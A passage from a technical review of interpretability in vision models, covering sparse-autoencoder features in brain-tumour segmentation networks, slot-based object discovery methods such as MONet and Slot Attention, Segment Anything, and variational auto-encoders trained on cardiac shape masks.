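*Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) used SAEs to compare segmentation networks trained on different groups of patients. The data were MRI scans of glioma, a type of brain tumour, in 1,251 adults, 99 children and 60 patients from sub-Saharan Africa, along with 576 scans of healthy brains. A separate network was trained on each group, using two designs, U-Net and the transformer-based SegFormer. The glioma networks label oedema, enhancing tumour, necrotic (dead) core and background.

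For each network, the team trained an SAE on one middle layer. The SAE had 16 times as many features as the layer had values, so an SAE for a layer with 320 values would have 5,120 features. On average, 32 features were active at once. SAEs half this size had broader features that were harder to interpret, while SAEs twice this size had many more features that were never active.

A program named each feature using the images that activated it most strongly. It measured what share of the activity fell inside each labelled region and along its boundary, how concentrated the activity was, how deep in the brain it lay and on which side. For example, a feature with most of its activity in oedema on the left would be named after left-sided oedema. Each tumour class had several features, which differed in position, size or spread.

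These names are based on a different comparison from those of Network Dissection. A feature that is active only in a small corner of the oedema has all its activity inside the oedema, but its IoU with the oedema is close to zero. Naming it "oedema" would suggest that it detects much more of the oedema than it does. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may only partly describe features with diffuse or overlapping activity. They do not report having clinicians or anyone else check the names.

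On 100 adult cases, tumour features accounted for 28.8% of the feature activity in SegFormer and 2.8% in the U-Net. The team interprets this as a difference in how the two designs use their internal features. The U-Net's skip connections, which bypass the middle layer, may partly explain the difference.

### Matching features between patient groups

SAE features have no fixed order, so comparing two networks requires matching their features first. Ahmed and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each pair of features, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. They then used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. They did this once with the encoder's weights and once with the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature and both similarities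 were at least 0.8. The table gives the results for SegFormer.

| Networks compared | Shared features (%) |
|---|---|
| Adult glioma and paediatric glioma | 58.9 |
| Adult glioma and sub-Saharan glioma | 43.2 |
| Adult glioma and healthy brains | 36.1 |
| Paediatric glioma and sub-Saharan glioma | 33.9 |
| Paediatric glioma and healthy brains | 28.9 |
| Sub-Saharan glioma and healthy brains | 19.2 |

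The order is plausible, because the adult network shares more with the other tumour networks than with the one for healthy brains. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the lower overlap with the sub-Saharan network to different scanners and poorer images. That network also had the fewest training scans, which could lower the overlap on its own.

The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many features two networks trained on the same patients would share, which the paper doesn't report. Nelson and colleagues found that separately trained networks can represent the same information in rotated or reordered codes. Two features for the same kind of tissue could then have a low cosine similarity, and the method would count each as specific to one group.

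A swapping experiment supports at least some of the matches. When the team replaced shared features in the adult network with their paediatric counterparts, the activity stayed in the same places. When they swapped unshared features in the same way, the activity became diffuse or disappeared.

### Changing features to correct the segmentation

To test whether features affect the output, Ahmed and colleagues changed the features' values, used the SAE's decoder to convert them back into activations, and ran the rest of the network on those activations. Changing features specific to the adult network strongly affected its performance on adult scans, while changing random features or features shared by all four networks had little effect. The shared features mostly represented background, boundaries and normal anatomy.

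The team then took the 60 worst cases in each tumour group and multiplied the most active features by various factors. For comparison, they tried two common corrections to the finished map. The table gives the average Dice score in per cent.

| Correction | Adult | Paediatric | Sub-Saharan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
| Filtering out disconnected regions | 25.7 | 47.4 | 55.7 |
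| Filtering out uncertain predictions | 27.5 | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| Amplifying SAE features | 43.0 | 62.0 | 63.8 |

They counted 70.6% of adult cases, 60.0% of paediatric cases and 63.3% of sub-Saharan cases as recovered. The headline figure of 70% therefore applies only to adults, whose average score after the correction was still 43.0%. Most of the helpful features represented background, and amplifying them removed tumour labels from healthy tissue.

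The largest gain came when the adult SegFormer was applied to children's scans. It labelled far too much tissue as oedema, and only 22.2% of the pixels it marked were correct. Subtracting a constant from the oedema features raised this precision to 73.7% and the Dice score for oedema from 39.4% to 74.2%. The average Dice score over all classes rose from 67.8% to 76.9%, although the score for necrotic core fell by two points. Filtering out disconnected regions instead raised the Dice score for oedema to 60.0%.

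In the other direction, the paediatric network missed oedema in adults. Multiplying the oedema features by a constant raised the oedema Dice score from 45.2% to 48.5% and the overall average from 70.6% to 71.4%. Adding a constant instead raised the oedema score slightly more, to 49.3%, but lowered the average to 69.2%.

The researchers found these gains by trying a wide range of constants and comparing the results with the true masks, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new scan. They suggest choosing the constant from signs such as the network's uncertainty, but did not test this. A simpler correction might also produce much of the same improvement. If the network marks too much oedema, lowering its final score for oedema at every pixel would reduce the excess without an SAE, but the paper doesn't compare the two methods.

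### Correlation, effect and prediction

Claims about what a feature means fall into three groups, which need different evidence:

- **Correlation:** the feature is active where the concept is present.
- **Effect:** changing the feature changes the network's output in the way its name suggests.
- **Prediction:** a person who knows the name can tell in advance when the feature will be active, or what changing it will do.

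*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly requires explanations of vision models to be understandable, testable in controlled experiments and precise enough to guide changes to a model's behaviour. In Med-SegLens, the automatic names are based on correlation. The corrections are evidence of an effect, but no one used the names to make predictions.

A feature that correlates with only one concept may still affect others when it is changed. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area. Most SAE features correlated with only one of these concepts, although each concept was spread over about ten features. But changing the feature that best matched a concept often affected several other concepts too. Similarly, changing a feature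 named "oedema" in a segmentation network could also affect the outline of the tumour core. The two-point drop in the necrotic score is a small sign of this.

### Comparing SAE features with human labels

Klotz and colleagues tested correlation more strictly on CLIP and DINOv2, two general-purpose networks that turn a photograph into a list of numbers. They used bird photographs labelled with attributes such as breast pattern, and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. For each label, a program chose up to three SAE features that together matched it best.

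A large enough set of random features will match some labels by luck, so the team subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. The trained SAEs all scored above this baseline but well below simple linear classifiers trained on the labels. Much of the labelled information was therefore present in the networks without appearing as separate features.

The team then used an image generator to change one thing at a time in an image, such as giving a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast or removing every umbrella from a street scene. A feature that represents spots should switch on after the first edit, and one that represents umbrellas should switch off after the second. Features from untrained SAEs hardly responded to the relevant edits.

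For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the match with the labels improved as the number of features grew to 2,048, but the response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, SAEs that matched the labels better were no more likely to respond correctly to the edits. Some features probably responded to a background or another object that usually appears with the labelled one. These edits are better evidence than correlation in ordinary photographs, but they change the image rather than the feature, so they don't test how the feature affects an output.

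Chiaburu and colleagues came closer to testing prediction, but they mostly used a language model instead of a person. They used the following procedure for each feature.

1. A captioning model describes the patches of images that strongly activate the feature, in a 4 × 4 grid.
2. The language model reads the captions for five of these images, along with the feature's activity in each patch, and proposes what the feature represents.
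3. It then reads captions for ten other images, five with strong activity and five chosen at random, and uses its explanation to predict the feature's activity in each patch.
4. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

The table gives averages over three vision networks and three image datasets. The reconstruction score is 1 if the SAE reproduces the activations perfectly.

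| Type of SAE | Share of features active | Reconstruction | Prediction score | Range of prediction scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.28–0.43 |

All three types reconstruct the activations well, so good reconstruction is little evidence that anyone can predict a feature. The standard SAEs are a poor test of sparse features because half their features were active. In one configuration, the prediction score fell from 0.35 to −0.01 when the researchers shuffled the captions, so the explanations contained real information. But captions leave out much of what is in an image, which may partly explain a low score.

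Sixteen people also tried the task on two features from a matching pursuit SAE, one for branches and one for water. Their average scores were 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. People could predict these two features moderately well, but two are too few to judge how readable the thousands of others are. Across 14 of the test images, the people's scores and the model's had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

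Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They found that SAE features had recognisable meanings, helped with images unlike the training data and could steer an image generator. These findings mainly support correlation and effect, and are compatible with low scores for prediction. None of the three evaluations used a segmentation network, so they are only indirect evidence about the names in Med-SegLens.

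### Inside Segment Anything

Natekar et al. and Ahmed et al. could compare hidden features with the classes their networks had learned to label. The original Segment Anything model outlines objects without having learned class labels, so it is less obvious whether its hidden values represent kinds of object at all, and there is little direct evidence on this.

*Segment Anything* (2023) includes a first look at its model's hidden features. The researchers computed the model's internal values for the image around a mask, then averaged those inside the mask to get one vector. In three examples, they searched the same image for the masks with the most similar vectors. These masks somewhat resembled the original in shape and kind, and the paper calls the findings preliminary.

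*Bridge the Points* (2024) compares the encoder's values within and between images. Within one image, the values are nearly the same all over an object and clearly different for the object next to it, which helps the model draw accurate masks. They are much less useful for finding the same kind of object in other images, where the values from DINOv2 work better. A direction that picks out a dog in one photograph may therefore fail to do so in the next, and a name chosen from a single image would be unreliable even if it fitted that image perfectly.

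## One latent vector for each object or part

The VAEs in earlier sections mostly compress a whole image into one list of numbers. This works for a picture of one object but not for a scene with several. Suppose an image shows a red square and a blue heart. If the latent dimensions record only which properties are present, the code "red, blue, square, heart" also fits a blue square and a red heart. If each object has its own set of dimensions, some rule must decide which object comes first. Under the rule "leftmost first", sliding the square slightly past the heart abruptly swaps the two sets of values, even though the image barely changes. A code with room for only two objects also can't represent a third.

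Masks avoid these problems. Once a mask isolates the square, an encoder can map it to its own latent vector, then do the same for the heart in the same format, so one dimension might represent hue in both vectors. Researchers call the latent vector reserved for each object or region a slot.

In *MONet*, Burgess, Matthey and colleagues (2019) first tested whether dividing a scene helps a VAE. They rendered small images of a room with a floor, walls, a strip of sky and one to three visible objects, and trained the same VAE in three ways. In the first run, they supplied the correct masks and the VAE encoded each element separately. In the second, it encoded the image as a whole. In the third, it received the masks of a different scene.

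The correct masks gave a much lower reconstruction error than the undivided image, at about the same total KL divergence. The wrong masks also divided the image into several regions, but they gave the highest reconstruction error and a higher KL divergence. The benefit therefore came from masks that fitted the scene, so a model that has to find its own masks can lower its loss by making them fit.

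### How MONet divides an image

MONet trains a U-Net and a VAE together, without labels. For each image it works as follows.

1. The program keeps a map called the scope, which gives the share of each pixel that no slot has taken yet. Every value starts at 1.
2. The U-Net receives the image and the scope, and proposes what fraction of the remaining share the next slot should take at each pixel. The slot's mask is the scope multiplied by this fraction.
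3. The remainder becomes the new scope, and the U-Net runs again. The last slot takes whatever is left.
4. The VAE's encoder receives the image together with one mask at a time, and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of 16 latent dimensions. All the slots use the same encoder.
5. The decoder turns each sampled vector into a full-size colour image and a predicted mask. The program combines the colour images according to the U-Net's masks.

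If α is the U-Net's proposal, s the scope and m the mask, then at step *k*

m_k = s_(k−1) α_k and s_k = s_(k−1)(1 − α_k)

For example, with three slots, suppose the U-Net first outputs 0.9 at a pixel. The first mask is then 0.9 there, and the scope falls to 0.1. If the U-Net next outputs 0.5, the second mask gets half of the remaining scope, 0.05, and the third mask gets the other 0.05. The three mask values add up to 1, as they do at every pixel.

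The U-Net gets no labels for its proposals, so it has to learn which ones are good from the reconstruction. Suppose the first slot's picture makes the pixel's true colour four times as probable as the other two pictures do. With the masks above, the weighted total is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. If the U-Net had output 0.5 at the first step, the total would have been 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The loss contains the negative logarithm of this total, so the first set of masks lowers it by about 0.39 nats. Training therefore teaches the U-Net to assign each pixel to the slot whose picture fits it best.

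The loss also includes the usual KL term for each slot, and a second KL term that penalises differences between the U-Net's masks and those the decoder predicts. Without the second term, a slot's vector could leave out the object's shape, because the U-Net's mask would already supply it. The skip connections in an ordinary U-Net similarly let shape information bypass the bottleneck.

Running the U-Net once per slot is slow when there are many slots. *VONet* (Yu and Xu, 2024) adapts the design to video and removes the scope. It computes all the masks in parallel, guided by a vector that summarises what each slot held in earlier frames.

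### What the masks and dimensions captured

In the room images, MONet learned separate masks for the floor and for each object, including part of its shadow. It combined the walls and the sky in one mask, although the dataset lists them separately and the model had enough slots to separate them. With two extra slots at test time, the trained model also handled empty rooms, rooms with six objects, and rooms with four objects of the same colour.

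Burgess and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other synthetic datasets. Multi-dSprites contains one to four coloured dSprites shapes on a plain background, and CLEVR contains up to ten simple rendered solids. MONet separated the objects in both, even where they partly hid one another. Since the loss doesn't depend on what a slot draws outside its mask, the decoder could also fill in the hidden parts of an object, and it often did so for half-hidden solids. Although the training images never showed that particular solid uncovered, they showed many similar ones.

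On Multi-dSprites, most slots' colour images were completely filled with the shape's colour, and the outline came from the mask. Someone who inspected only the colour image would conclude that the slot had no information about shape, even though the decoder's predicted mask might contain all of it.

To interpret the 16 dimensions, the researchers made latent traversals for slots from the room images. Some dimensions, such as one that changed an object's shape, affected only slots that held objects. Others affected only the slot for the walls and sky. Dimensions for the camera's viewpoint affected every kind of slot, and one dimension changed both the size and the kind of element in a slot. A label such as "dimension 5 is shape" may therefore apply to slots that hold objects but not to the background slot.

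The team named the dimensions by eye and published only a selection of the traversals, so these are weaker evidence than a user study or a disentanglement score. They acknowledged that they had not fully assessed how the model reuses a dimension for different kinds of element. They did not try the model on natural photographs.

### Slot Attention and DINOSAUR

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) fills all the slots at the same time, whereas MONet fills them one after another. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. The slots start as random vectors drawn from one learned normal distribution, and the program then updates them three times. In each update, it scores how well every slot matches every grid position, and converts the scores at each position into shares that add up to 1. For example, if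 there are two slots and they score 2 and 0 at a position, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12. The program then moves each slot towards the average of the feature vectors, weighted by that slot's shares.

Slot Attention has no fixed order of slots, so the slot that holds the cube in one run may hold the sphere in the next. The team compared it with an ordinary network that outputs an ordered list of slots, using the adjusted Rand index. This index compares pairs of pixels to measure how closely the predicted grouping matches the true one. A perfect grouping scores 100% and a random one about 0%. On CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, Slot Attention scored 98.8%, MONet 96.2% and the ordered list 60.4%. On Multi-dSprites, the scores were 91.3%, 90.4% and 60.3%. The ordering problem from the start of this section therefore seems to matter in practice.

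Slot Attention also replaces the VAE with a plain auto-encoder. Without a KL term, it loses one of the pressures that might separate an object's properties into different dimensions.

Neither method works well on photographs. Yang and Yang (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images*, trained more than 200 models, including MONet and Slot Attention, on synthetic and real images with two to six objects each. The models did well on the synthetic images but failed on the real ones, even when the background was blank. MONet tended to split objects, while Slot Attention tended to merge them.

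To find the cause, Yang and Yang simplified the real objects and trained the models again. Painting each object in its average colour improved the masks considerably for almost every method, and so did giving the objects in an image clearly different textures. Smoothing their outlines helped less. With colour, texture, outline and size all simplified, the models did about as well as on synthetic images. The models had mostly learned to find regions of uniform, distinctive colour, which are whole objects in CLEVR but may be only part of an object in a photograph, such as the sleeve of a shirt.

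DINOSAUR, a later method, keeps Slot Attention but has the decoder reconstruct the features that a pretrained vision network computes from the image, instead of the pixels. *QASA* (2026) credits this change with making slots work better on real images. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs, using mean best overlap. This metric takes the highest IoU that any predicted mask achieves with each true mask and averages these values. Slot Attention scored 24.6% and DINOSAUR 44.0%.

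The new target makes the slots harder to interpret. DINOSAUR's decoder outputs features instead of an image, so changing one number in a slot does not produce a picture that a person can look at. A latent traversal would require another network to turn the features into pixels.

### Why a readable mask can come with unreadable numbers

A slot's mask shows which region the slot covers, but not which properties of the region the vector records or in which dimensions. Even when a model recovers the right objects under the theorem of Matthes and colleagues, a single number in an object's vector may depend on both size and position.

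Chatzisavvas and colleagues froze DINOSAUR's slots and trained small networks to predict each object's class and position from its vector. The networks predicted the class correctly 74% of the time, but their predicted positions accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the true ones, both horizontally and vertically. Position was hard to recover from the vector, even though it is easy to compute from the object's mask. The prediction networks may have been too simple, and some slots covered more than one object, which would also lower the score.

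Conversely, a vector may contain information from outside its mask. MONet's encoder receives the whole image along with the mask, and nothing in the design stops it from encoding pixels the mask excludes. The KL term discourages this, because the extra information increases the penalty without helping to reconstruct the region. In Slot Attention, each feature vector already summarises an area around its grid position, so a slot can also take in information from outside its mask. A researcher could test for this leakage by repainting everything outside the mask and measuring how much the slot's vector changes.

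An object may also be spread over several slots. Chatzisavvas and colleagues tried to remove objects from pictures by deleting their slots in SlotDiffusion, a model that draws images from slots. Parts of an object sometimes remained because other slots had encoded them. Each mask looked reasonable even though no single slot described the whole object.

### Masks from ready-made segmentation models

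The masks and the object vectors can come from different networks. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, propose taking the masks from a pretrained segmentation model. For each mask, their program paints the rest of the image grey, crops the image to the object, enlarges the crop and passes it to an image encoder. The encoder cannot use any pixel outside the mask, which prevents most of the leakage just described.

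The mask comparison used MOVi-E, a set of synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 realistic objects in front of detailed backgrounds. HQES and Segment Anything are segmentation models that were trained on images with masks, though not on MOVi-E. The other three methods use slots.

| Model | Adjusted Rand index (%) | Mean best overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| SlotDiffusion | 67.6 | 26.4 |
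| FT-DINOSAUR | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| Segment Anything | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The gap is much larger for mean best overlap because the adjusted Rand index, as used here, excludes background pixels. A mask that covers an object and a wide margin around it can therefore have a perfect adjusted Rand index but a low IoU.

Slot methods can do better than 29.9%. Chatzisavvas and colleagues list 40.1% for SPOT, a slot method trained on MOVi-E itself, and reached 41.4% by adding their own technique to it, though both scores are still far below 63.8%. HQES had its own advantage, because it learned from 151,000 images with masks, while the slot methods had to discover objects without any. The comparison therefore shows which masks are better to use, but not which method learns more from unlabelled images.

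Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that slot research has largely reached its goal of isolating objects, though by an unexpected route, and that researchers need not avoid labels on principle. People who study slots as a model of infant perception might object that infants see no labelled masks, but infants can use motion and depth, which a still image lacks.

### Choosing the mask that matters

Isolating objects is useful if it improves later decisions. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on images with misleading backgrounds, using CLIP, which classifies images by comparing them with phrases. One dataset, Waterbirds, contains land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, so a classifier that relies on the background will misclassify a duck in a forest.

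A segmentation model returns many masks for each picture, and only one of them shows the bird. The researchers selected either the mask for which the predictions of five versions of CLIP were least uncertain or the mask that gave the correct answer the highest probability. The second method is possible only in an experiment. The table shows the results with HQES masks, with accuracy on the worst-scoring group of images for Waterbirds and UrbanCars.

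| Dataset | Whole image (%) | Mask chosen by certainty (%) | Mask chosen with the correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars | 87.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-9, mixed backgrounds | 91.9 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet-D, unusual backgrounds | 17.6 | 60.4 | 68.0 |

The method in the last column uses the correct answer to choose a mask, which can raise accuracy even if the masks are useless. Suppose a classifier guessed independently between two classes on each of five masks. It would be right on at least one mask in 97% of images (1 − 0.5⁵), and the method would pick a mask where it was right. Rubinstein and colleagues checked for this problem on Waterbirds, where the true masks are known. The true masks gave 96.7% accuracy, close to the 96.0% in the table, and in a sample of 100 images the method picked something other than the bird only five times.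 The researchers did not run this check on the other datasets.

Choosing the mask by certainty is the realistic case. Compared with classifying the whole image, it greatly improved accuracy on ImageNet-D but lowered it on ImageNet-9. The researchers regard the choice of mask as the main unsolved step, and suggest that future work could use human feedback, with a person pointing at the relevant object.

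The way a mask is applied also matters, and removing the background works better than only marking the object. AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP, takes the mask as an extra channel but still receives the background. When the correct answer was used to choose the mask, it scored 89.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 96.0% for grey backgrounds.

Removing the background can also test whether a model's errors come from relying on it. CLIP is 15.0 percentage points less accurate on animals in unusual surroundings than on animals in typical ones. When Rubinstein and colleagues removed the background from both sets of photographs, a gap of 8.5 points remained, so more than half of the difference must have some other cause, such as one set containing animals that are harder to recognise.

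Evidence from 2026 on how useful slots are is also mixed. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict how a simulated scene changes when an agent acts, and used the predictions to plan. In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, planning succeeded more often when the slots separated the objects better. The correlation between success rate and mean best overlap was 0.94, though the gains levelled off once the slots were good. The slots came from successive stages of one training run, so other aspects of the representation may have improved at the same time.

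Nazirjonov and colleagues then changed the objects' appearance. The model with slots lost the least accuracy, but a model without slots, which planned directly with similar pretrained features, was nearly as robust. A third model, which learned its features from scratch, did much worse. Much of the robustness thus seems to come from the pretrained features that good slot models now rely on, and less from the division into objects.

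### Segment Anything, from clicks to phrases

The first two Segment Anything models outline one object for each prompt, which can be a click, a box or a rough mask. The second also follows the object through a video. SAM 3, which Carion and colleagues released in November 2025, can also take a phrase as a prompt and outline every object that matches it.

Given a phrase, SAM 3 predicts whether it applies to anything in the image separately from where. One part of the network estimates the probability that the phrase applies to anything in the image. Other parts each propose a region and score how well it matches the phrase. A region's final score is the product of that probability and its match score. If the phrase is "red apple" and the image contains only green apples, the probability might be 0.1, so even a region with a match score of 0.9 ends up at 0.09.

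SAM 3 reached an average precision of 48.8 on LVIS, a dataset of photographs showing many kinds of objects, without training on it. The best earlier system reached 38.5. Average precision is higher when a model finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections. On the benchmark that Carion and colleagues built, which has 207,000 different phrases, SAM 3 scored at least twice as high as the systems they compared it with.

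To produce the training data, human annotators first accepted or rejected masks that a model had proposed. The team then trained language models on these decisions and reports that these models checked masks with nearly human accuracy. This roughly doubled the speed of the work and let people concentrate on the failures. The reported accuracy is for judging finished masks, which is easier than drawing them.

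SAM 3 outputs masks, so an encoder still has to turn each object's masked region into a latent vector, as in Rubinstein and colleagues' work.

### Wheels, cars and rows of cars

Someone who clicks on the wheel of a parked car could mean the wheel, the car or the row of cars. All three are sensible regions, and each lies inside the next. Suppose a wheel covers 60 pixels, a car 1,000 and a row of three cars 3,000. The IoU is 0.06 between the wheel and the car, and 0.33 between the car and the row. If the annotators outlined cars, both the wheel and the row would count as errors at the usual threshold of 0.5.

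A score for "object discovery" measures agreement with the level at which someone chose to annotate, such as whole objects or their parts, and that choice can change the score greatly. If a model outlines a whole car perfectly and the true mask is the whole car, its mean best overlap is 1. If the true masks are instead two wheels of 60 pixels each and a body of 880, the best overlaps are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.88, and the mean is 0.33.

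To deal with this ambiguity, Carion and colleagues' SAM 3 predicts three masks for each object that it follows through a video, with a confidence for each mask, and keeps the most confident one. A phrase narrows the choice further, since "wheel" and "car" refer to different regions. But the user has to keep to one level. Someone who has asked for "fish" can't refine the result with an example that shows only the tail, and should change the phrase instead. When small objects were hard to separate, annotators could draw one mask around the whole group, like outlining the row of cars.

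Models that discover regions without labels have no phrase to guide them, so the training objective determines the level at which they divide an image. MONet's masks follow what its VAE can easily reconstruct as one piece, which would explain why it joined the walls to the sky. Yang and Yang's experiments suggest that colour has the most influence on the regions when a model is trained to reconstruct pixels. Yang and Yang also argue that "object" has no precise general definition, because the principles psychologists use to describe how people group what they see are subjective.

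The number of slots matters too, and the user normally fixes it in advance. With more slots than objects, several slots may compete for one object. Chatzisavvas and colleagues merge such slots during training if their masks overlap enough. They measure the overlap with a version of IoU for masks with fractional values:

overlap = Σ pq / Σ (p + q − pq)

Here *p* and *q* are the two slots' shares of a pixel, and the sums run over all pixels. If two slots share every pixel of a car equally, then p = q = 0.5 and their overlap is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. If the overlap is above the threshold, which the program sets from the overlaps measured in training, the program replaces the two vectors with their weighted average. On PASCAL VOC, merging raised DINOSAUR's mean best overlap from 44.0% to 47.8%.

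This rule removes duplicates but doesn't determine what counts as a part. If one slot holds a car's wheel and another holds its body, the rule keeps them separate because their pixels don't overlap. Whether that is a mistake depends on the user's task. Counting cars requires one slot for each car, while finding flat tyres requires one for each wheel.

MONet and Slot Attention can't produce one set of masks that includes both a whole car and one of its wheels. Their masks add up to 1 at every pixel, so a pixel that belongs fully to the wheel's slot can't also belong to the car's. A segmentation model that processes one prompt at a time doesn't have this restriction, so it can return overlapping masks for the wheel and the car. A second encoder can then compute a vector for each.

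## Variational auto-encoders trained on segmentation masks

Unlike MONet's encoder, which also receives the image, an encoder that receives only a mask has no information about colour, lighting or texture, so its latent dimensions can describe only shape and layout. If a program first aligns every mask to the same position and orientation, they can describe only shape and size.

Training on segmentation masks suits the heart because doctors use changes in its shape to diagnose disease. In some MRI scans, scar tissue from a heart attack appears as a bright patch in the muscle. But a mask omits this patch, so no latent dimension can represent the scar unless it has changed the muscle's outline.

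### From a scan to a latent vector

*Interpretable cardiac anatomy modeling using variational mesh autoencoders* (Beetz, Corral Acero and colleagues, 2022) uses MRI scans of 1,021 patients, taken a median of three days after a heart attack. The method has three steps.

1. One U-Net finds the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body, and crops and turns the image. A second U-Net outlines the ventricle's muscular wall in each slice of the scan.
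2. A program fits a template mesh, a surface made of triangles, to the outlines. Every patient's mesh has the same 2,450 corner points, so a given point marks roughly the same place on every heart.
3. A VAE compresses the 7,350 coordinates of these points into 16 latent dimensions.

The team trained one VAE on hearts at their fullest and another on hearts at their most contracted. On test patients, the average distance between the original and rebuilt surfaces was less than 1.36 mm, the average pixel size of the scans. A VAE can also take the mask itself as a three-dimensional grid. In the team's comparison, however, that grid had about 2.1 million values, and the rebuilt surfaces were less accurate.

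They then made latent traversals from the average heart, covering three standard deviations in each direction. The four most active dimensions changed the heart's overall size, the pointedness of its tip, the tilt of its base, and its curvature and length. The least active dimension had no easily visible effect.

Even a clear change in shape can be labelled in more than one way. Suppose the ventricle wall in a cross-section is a ring with an outer radius of 35 mm and an inner radius of 25 mm, and a latent dimension thickens it inwards by 2 mm. The area of muscle rises by 16% and the area of the cavity falls by 15%, so the dimension could be labelled "wall thickness" or "chamber size". A dimension that enlarged the chamber at constant wall thickness would move both edges outwards.

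Beetz and colleagues also used the latent values to predict which patients would die, have another heart attack or develop heart failure within a year. Seventy-four patients had at least one of these outcomes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the latent values of the contracted hearts scored 0.671, compared with 0.627 for the contracted volume alone. The gain from the extra shape information was small, since scores varied by about 0.04 between test splits.

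### From a healthy heart to a diseased one

Biffi, Oktay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Interpretable Anatomical Features Through Deep Generative Models*, trained a VAE on masks to recognise hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited disease that thickens the heart muscle. They started with 686 patients and 679 healthy volunteers and discarded scans with strong motion or incomplete coverage of the ventricle. Their experiments used 887 people, with 537 for training, 150 for validation and 200 for testing.

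The encoder took two aligned masks of each person's left ventricular muscle, one when the ventricle was fullest and one when it was most contracted, and encoded them in 64 latent dimensions. A second network predicted the disease from the means of these dimensions. The researchers trained this network and the auto-encoder together, so the latent space had to support diagnosis as well as reconstruction.

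The model correctly classified all 200 test subjects and 36 of 40 people from an outside dataset. In three of the four errors, the mask did not cover the whole ventricle. The patients averaged 57 years old and 27% were women, while the volunteers averaged 41 years old and 55% were women. Heart shape also varies with age and sex, so these differences could have made the two groups easier to separate and contributed to the perfect score.

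To see what the classifier responded to, Biffi and colleagues started from a healthy heart and repeatedly changed every latent mean μ_i by

0.1 × ∂y/∂μ_i

where y is the network's output for the disease. Each step therefore raised the predicted probability of disease. The decoded hearts gained muscle and lost cavity volume, and the septum, the wall between the two ventricles, thickened more than the rest. This is the typical pattern of the disease. Midway, when the network was undecided, the ventricle looked normal at its fullest but had a thick wall when contracted.

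This path changes all 64 dimensions at once, so it shows what the direction means but not what any single dimension means. The published example also starts from only one healthy heart. In a follow-up, *Explainable Anatomical Shape Analysis through Deep Hierarchical Generative Models* (2019), Biffi and others arranged the latent variables in a hierarchy and classified the disease from the highest level. Decoding different values at that level shows the corresponding anatomy.

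### Tying a dimension to a measurement

In *Attri-VAE*, Cetin and colleagues chose in advance what some of the dimensions should follow. The encoder receives images of the left ventricle with their grey levels, not masks, but the masks supply measurements such as chamber volume and wall thickness. For each pair of patients *i* and *j* in a training batch, the extra loss is

|tanh(10(z_i − z_j)) − sgn(a_i − a_j)|

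where *z* is the chosen latent value, *a* is the measurement, and sgn is 1 for a positive difference and −1 for a negative one. Suppose the chamber volumes are 150 ml and 120 ml. If the first patient's latent value is higher by 0.3, the loss is about 0.005, and if it is lower by 0.3, the loss is about 1.995. Training thus puts the patients in the right order, but a step of a given size in *z* need not correspond to a fixed number of millilitres.

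The dataset contained 67 people who had had a heart attack and 33 healthy people, split into 70 for training and 30 for testing. Varying the latent dimensions for chamber volume and muscle volume changed the images as expected. Varying those for age, sex and smoking produced no visible change, even though their "interpretability scores" were 0.93, 0.98 and 0.70. A dimension can therefore predict an attribute almost perfectly even if varying it doesn't show what that attribute looks like in the heart.

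The model distinguished heart attack patients from healthy people with an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.97 on its own test set, but only 0.55 to 0.58 on 40 people from an outside dataset, where guessing would give 0.50. The outside scans came from a different type of MRI. Biffi and colleagues' mask model reached 0.90 on people from the same outside dataset, though for a different disease. Masks may have helped by removing differences between scan types, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

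### Shape factors and genes

A genome-wide association study tests millions of genetic variants, one at a time, for an association with a trait. In studies of the heart, the trait is usually a standard measurement such as chamber volume. Bonazzola, Ferrante and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised ensemble-based phenotyping enhances discoverability of genes related to left-ventricular morphology*, used latent dimensions as the traits instead. They had meshes of the filled left ventricle for 48,651 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study that also collects DNA.

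Separate training runs produce different dimensions, and the team made use of this. They pooled 384 latent dimensions from 36 runs with different starting weights and settings. (Only some runs included a KL term, so the others were plain auto-encoders.) For every variant and dimension, they fitted

z = bX + noise

where X is the number of copies of the variant a person carries: 0, 1 or 2. To allow for the extra tests, they divided the usual significance threshold by the number of dimensions.

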